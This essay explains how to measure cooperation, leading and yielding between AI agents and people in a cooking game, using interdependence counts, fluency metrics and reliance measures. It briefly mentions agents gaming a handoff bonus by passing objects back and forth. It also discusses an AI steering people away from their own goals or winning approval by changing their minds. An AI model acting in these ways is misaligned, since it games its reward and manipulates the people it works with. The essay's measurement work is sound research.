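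*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) paired agents with copies of themselves in this kitchen. Agents trained with HSP and with COLE, another method that uses a population of partners, both scored 120 points. But the COLE agents made productive use of each other's work about ten times a game, compared with about twice for the HSP agents. The score also doesn't show who chose the plan. An AI that follows a skilled onion cook can finish with the same score as one that gets a tomato cook to switch early.

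### Counting when one cook uses another's work

Biswas, Palod and colleagues measure cooperation by first describing each action by the facts it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Suppose a person passes an onion to an AI across the counter. The table leaves out facts that don't matter here.

| Step | Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Person puts the onion down | Person holds the onion, counter is empty | Onion is on the counter | Person holds the onion, counter is empty |
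| 14 | AI picks it up | Onion is on the counter, AI's hands are empty | AI holds the onion | Onion is on the counter, AI's hands are empty |
| 17 | AI puts it in the pot | AI holds the onion, pot has room | Onion is in the pot | AI holds the onion |

Two actions are interdependent if one player's action makes true what a later action by the other player needs:

add(aⱼ at time t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ at time t + k), where i and j are different players

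Here, add(a) is the set of facts that action a makes true, and pre(a) is the set that a needs. The person's action at step 10 and the AI's at step 14 meet this condition, because the AI needs the onion on the counter. The actions at steps 14 and 17 don't, because the AI performs both.

An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. First, the object must contribute to the goal, so the onion has to end up in a soup that the team serves. Second, the object must not go in a circle, which means that the giver must not get it back in the same state and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

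If the team serves the soup, the exchange counts as one constructive interdependence. If the AI puts the onion back on the counter and the person picks it up, or if time runs out before anyone serves the soup, the exchange is not constructive. If the AI walks past the onion and takes one from the dispenser instead, the researchers record an offer that the AI didn't accept.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues tested four agents in Counter Circuit with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for them. MEP ignored 76% of the onions and COLE 89%, while HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored nothing. The researchers then ran a study with 31 people.

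| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive interdependencies | Person's offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive interdependencies | Person's offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas, Palod and colleagues conclude that the score reliably indicates cooperation only when the task requires cooperation.

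The strong correlation is partly due to the kitchen's layout. With each soup worth 20 points, all four agents in Forced Coordination averaged about four constructive interdependencies per soup, which matches the three onions and one dish that one player has to pass to the other. The count there therefore adds little information beyond the score. In Counter Circuit, COLE averaged 0.5 per soup and FCP 0.9, even though FCP ignored nearly every offer. People may have used things that FCP put down. It would help to report the count per soup and to separate the cases where the AI gives from those where it receives.

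People's impressions were more favourable than the counts. In Counter Circuit, when asked whether their partner responded to their attempts to work together, they gave an average score of 3.33 out of 5, slightly above the neutral 3.

Some ignored offers may not have been offers, because people also put onions down to free their hands. The measure doesn't count it when an agent helps by keeping out of the way, since no object changes hands. It also doesn't distinguish leading from following, because a person who uses the AI's onion may have switched recipe or may have been making onion soup all along.

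Biswas, Palod and colleagues also tried adding the count of constructive interdependencies to the training reward. The agents produced more of them but scored about the same, so there is no sign that the extra cooperation helped. The rule against returning objects prevents the trick that Sheng and Paleja's cooks used to earn a handoff bonus, but an agent could still pass onions over the counter when carrying them would be just as quick.

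### Who commits first, and what happens after a refusal

To find out who chose the plan, researchers can record who commits to it first, as Biswas and colleagues did with NestRL. But the player who commits first may not have led, because the other might have chosen the same plan anyway. A better test would have the AI start on a recipe picked at random. If people make onion soup in 80% of games when the AI starts with onions and in 75% when it starts with tomatoes, the AI has changed few plans.

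Another measure is initiative entropy, which *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses to describe how evenly a team shares initiative. If p_u is the share of initiatives that come from member u, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_u log₂ p_u

For two partners, H is 1 if each takes half the initiatives and about 0.47 if one takes 90%. H is the same whether the person or the AI takes the 90%, so it can't show whether the right partner took the initiative.

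*Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) comes closer by varying which partner starts nearer the goal and is therefore better placed to act. The model can move its own character or give the human a turn. The researchers report how often the model acts itself when the human has no head start and, separately, how often it uses the human when the human starts closer. A model that always acts itself would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The researchers also distinguish turns given with advice from those given without, so a model that hands over the action but keeps directing it doesn't look fully deferential.

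The length of a probe is harder to interpret. Sriraman and colleagues count any action that doesn't match a rigid partner's as a probe, so an agent acting at random would count as probing for the whole game. Switching after a failed probe, which NestRL's agent did in most cases, can mislead in the same way. An agent that changes plan in 60% of games whether its partner accepts or refuses isn't responding to the partner. Researchers should therefore compare how often an agent switches after a refusal and after an acceptance.

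### Measuring fluency

Roboticists often measure fluency, or how smoothly partners work together. *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) calls it the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team. *MAD-TN* (Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, 2019) describes Hoffman's four timing measures.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
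| Human idle time | How long the person does nothing | A welcome rest looks like a wait for the robot |
| Robot idle time | How long the robot does nothing | Waiting for a response to a probe looks like being stuck |
| Concurrent activity | How long both are active at once | The two may be working on incompatible plans |
| Functional delay | The gap between one partner finishing and the other starting work that depends on it | A prompt response can support a poor plan |

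In the onion example, the functional delay is four steps. A functional delay is negative when a partner starts early, such as when a robot begins to pick something up before the person has finished putting it down.

Hoffman asked people to rate videos of a simulated person and robot. According to Isaacson and colleagues, functional delay correlated most strongly with how fluent the teamwork looked. Human idle time also correlated significantly, but robot idle time and concurrent activity didn't. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues repeated the test in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (2023), with videos of a real robot and about 50 viewers per comparison. Most ratings hardly changed between videos. The clearest difference was that teams looked more fluent when concurrent activity rose from 28% to 49% of the task. The time when both the human and the robot were idle fell in the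 same videos, so either change could explain the result.

Participants in both studies only watched, and Isaacson and colleagues expect that people would mind an idle robot more if they were working beside it. The task also affects the measurements. In *Grip-that-there* (2021), concurrent activity was usually higher in a task that needed more coordination, although coordination tends to add waiting. The researchers suggest this was because the robot took longer than the person to do each action.

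Hoffman's questionnaire has eight statements, such as "the robot was uncooperative" and "the human was the most important member of the team". Someone might agree with the second because the robot deferred well or because it did nothing useful. The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) scores the questionnaire's development at 46%, with six of 13 criteria met. The entry lists evidence of reliability and validity, but no test of whether the eight statements measure the same thing.

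Even perfect fluency measures would favour partners who follow. A cook who interrupts to propose a better recipe would score as less fluent than one who helps make the slower soup all game without a pause.

### Counting two errors separately

To test leading and yielding directly, researchers need partners whose adaptability they know. Sriraman and colleagues wrote some by hand. In the matrix game, one partner repeats a default action until it sees the agent play another particular action, then switches to that action for the rest of the game. Because the researchers know what each partner can do, they can calculate the best score an agent could get with it.

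In the version where every action has a different value, ConventionPlay reached 81% of the possible score and Fictitious Co-Play reached 39% when paired with adaptive partners trained by reinforcement learning. With the hand-written partners, the figures were 51% and 49%. How well an agent appears to lead can therefore depend heavily on what makes the test partners switch, so researchers should use several kinds of partner.

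A percentage of the best possible score still combines two errors. An agent can fail to lead a partner who would have followed it to something better, or fail to yield to a partner who wouldn't have followed. These errors are counted separately in the invented example below.

As before, a full game of onion soup is worth 300 points, tomato soup 200 and mixed soup nothing. Each agent plays 100 games, and every partner starts with tomatoes. In 50 games, the partner is adaptive and switches to onions once the agent has used them for a tenth of the game. In the other 50, the partner is rigid and never switches. The researchers record a missed lead if an adaptive partner makes tomato soup to the end, and a late yield if the agent is still using onions with a rigid partner after a fifth of the game.

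The cautious agent tries onions in only ten games of each kind and yields after 10% of the game if the partner hasn't switched. The persistent agent always tries onions. With rigid partners, it yields after 10% of the game in ten games and after 35% in the other 40. A third agent always tries onions and always yields after 10% of the game.

| Agent (invented numbers) | Average with adaptive partners | Average with rigid partners | Overall average | Missed leads | Late yields |
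|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 214 | 196 | 205 | 80% | 0% |
| Persistent | 270 | 140 | 205 | 0% | 80% |
| Always tries, yields early | 270 | 180 | 225 | 0% | 0% |

The cautious and persistent agents have the same overall average but need opposite corrections. Their averages are equal only because half the partners adapt. If four in five partners were rigid, the cautious agent would average 200 and the persistent one 166. If four in five were adaptive, the cautious agent would average 210 and the persistent one 244.

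A missed lead isn't always a bad decision. When four in five partners are rigid, the third agent, which makes neither error, averages 198, slightly less than the cautious one. In this example, a successful lead gains 70 points and an early yield loses 20, so trying to lead is worthwhile only if the partner has more than a 20/90 (about 22%) chance of adapting. Researchers should report the mix of partners with the error rates, and say whether the agent could learn the mix.

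Evaluators also have to choose when a yield counts as late. An agent that yields after a tenth of the game will yield too early for partners who need slightly longer to respond, so the test should include partners with different reaction times. It should also include partners who already use the better plan, to catch agents that lead them away from it. Varying which soup is worth more, which would also help in training, would reveal agents that have only learned to push onions.

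Researchers can't set a real person's adaptability, but they can influence it. For example, they could pay some participants for the team's score and others only for tomato soup.

### Borrowing from research on AI advice

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. They reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately.

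A simple measure is the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to the AI's. It counts good and bad changes alike. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) instead uses two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people change their answer when they start out wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong.

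People can get better at accepting correct advice while getting worse at rejecting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more correct advice but also to give up more of their own correct answers.

People can make more correct choices without getting better at judging advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of correct choices, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on how often people followed the advice didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice. The paper therefore doesn't treat the gain as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

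An AI partner has to decide whether to go along with the person, which reverses the roles in advice studies. Those studies usually record the person's answer before showing them the AI's. Researchers could likewise record which plan the AI would choose before it sees the person act. The outcome also depends on whether the person would switch plans, which adds a row that advice studies don't need.

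| | AI goes along with the person | AI keeps pushing its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Person's plan is better | Correct deference | Wrong insistence |
| AI's plan is better and the person would switch | Missed lead | Correct lead |
| AI's plan is better but the person wouldn't switch | Correct yield | Late yield |

### When only the person knows the goal

All three rows depend on someone being able to say which plan is better. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If an AI in the soup kitchen gets a tomato lover to switch, it was right to lead when judged by the game's score, but wrong to insist when judged by the person's own goal.

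In simulation, researchers can give partners private rewards, as Yu and colleagues did, and count errors according to the partner's reward instead of the game's. In a study with people, researchers could give each participant a card that the AI can't see. Some cards would offer a bonus for points and others a bonus for tomato soup. If the AI steers both groups towards onions equally often, it isn't taking their goals into account, however high the team scores.

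If people disagree about which plan is better, researchers can report an agent's error rates under each view instead of choosing one. For instance, a restaurant owner might judge plans by soups per hour, while the cooks judge them by how tiring the work is. An agent that makes few errors by the owner's standard could make many by the cooks'.

Cards work only for goals that someone can write down in advance. A person who asks for help with a report may not know what they want until they see a draft, so there is no earlier answer to compare with the AI's choice. Asking them afterwards helps, but they may approve only because the AI changed their mind, as with Bob and his conspiracy theories.
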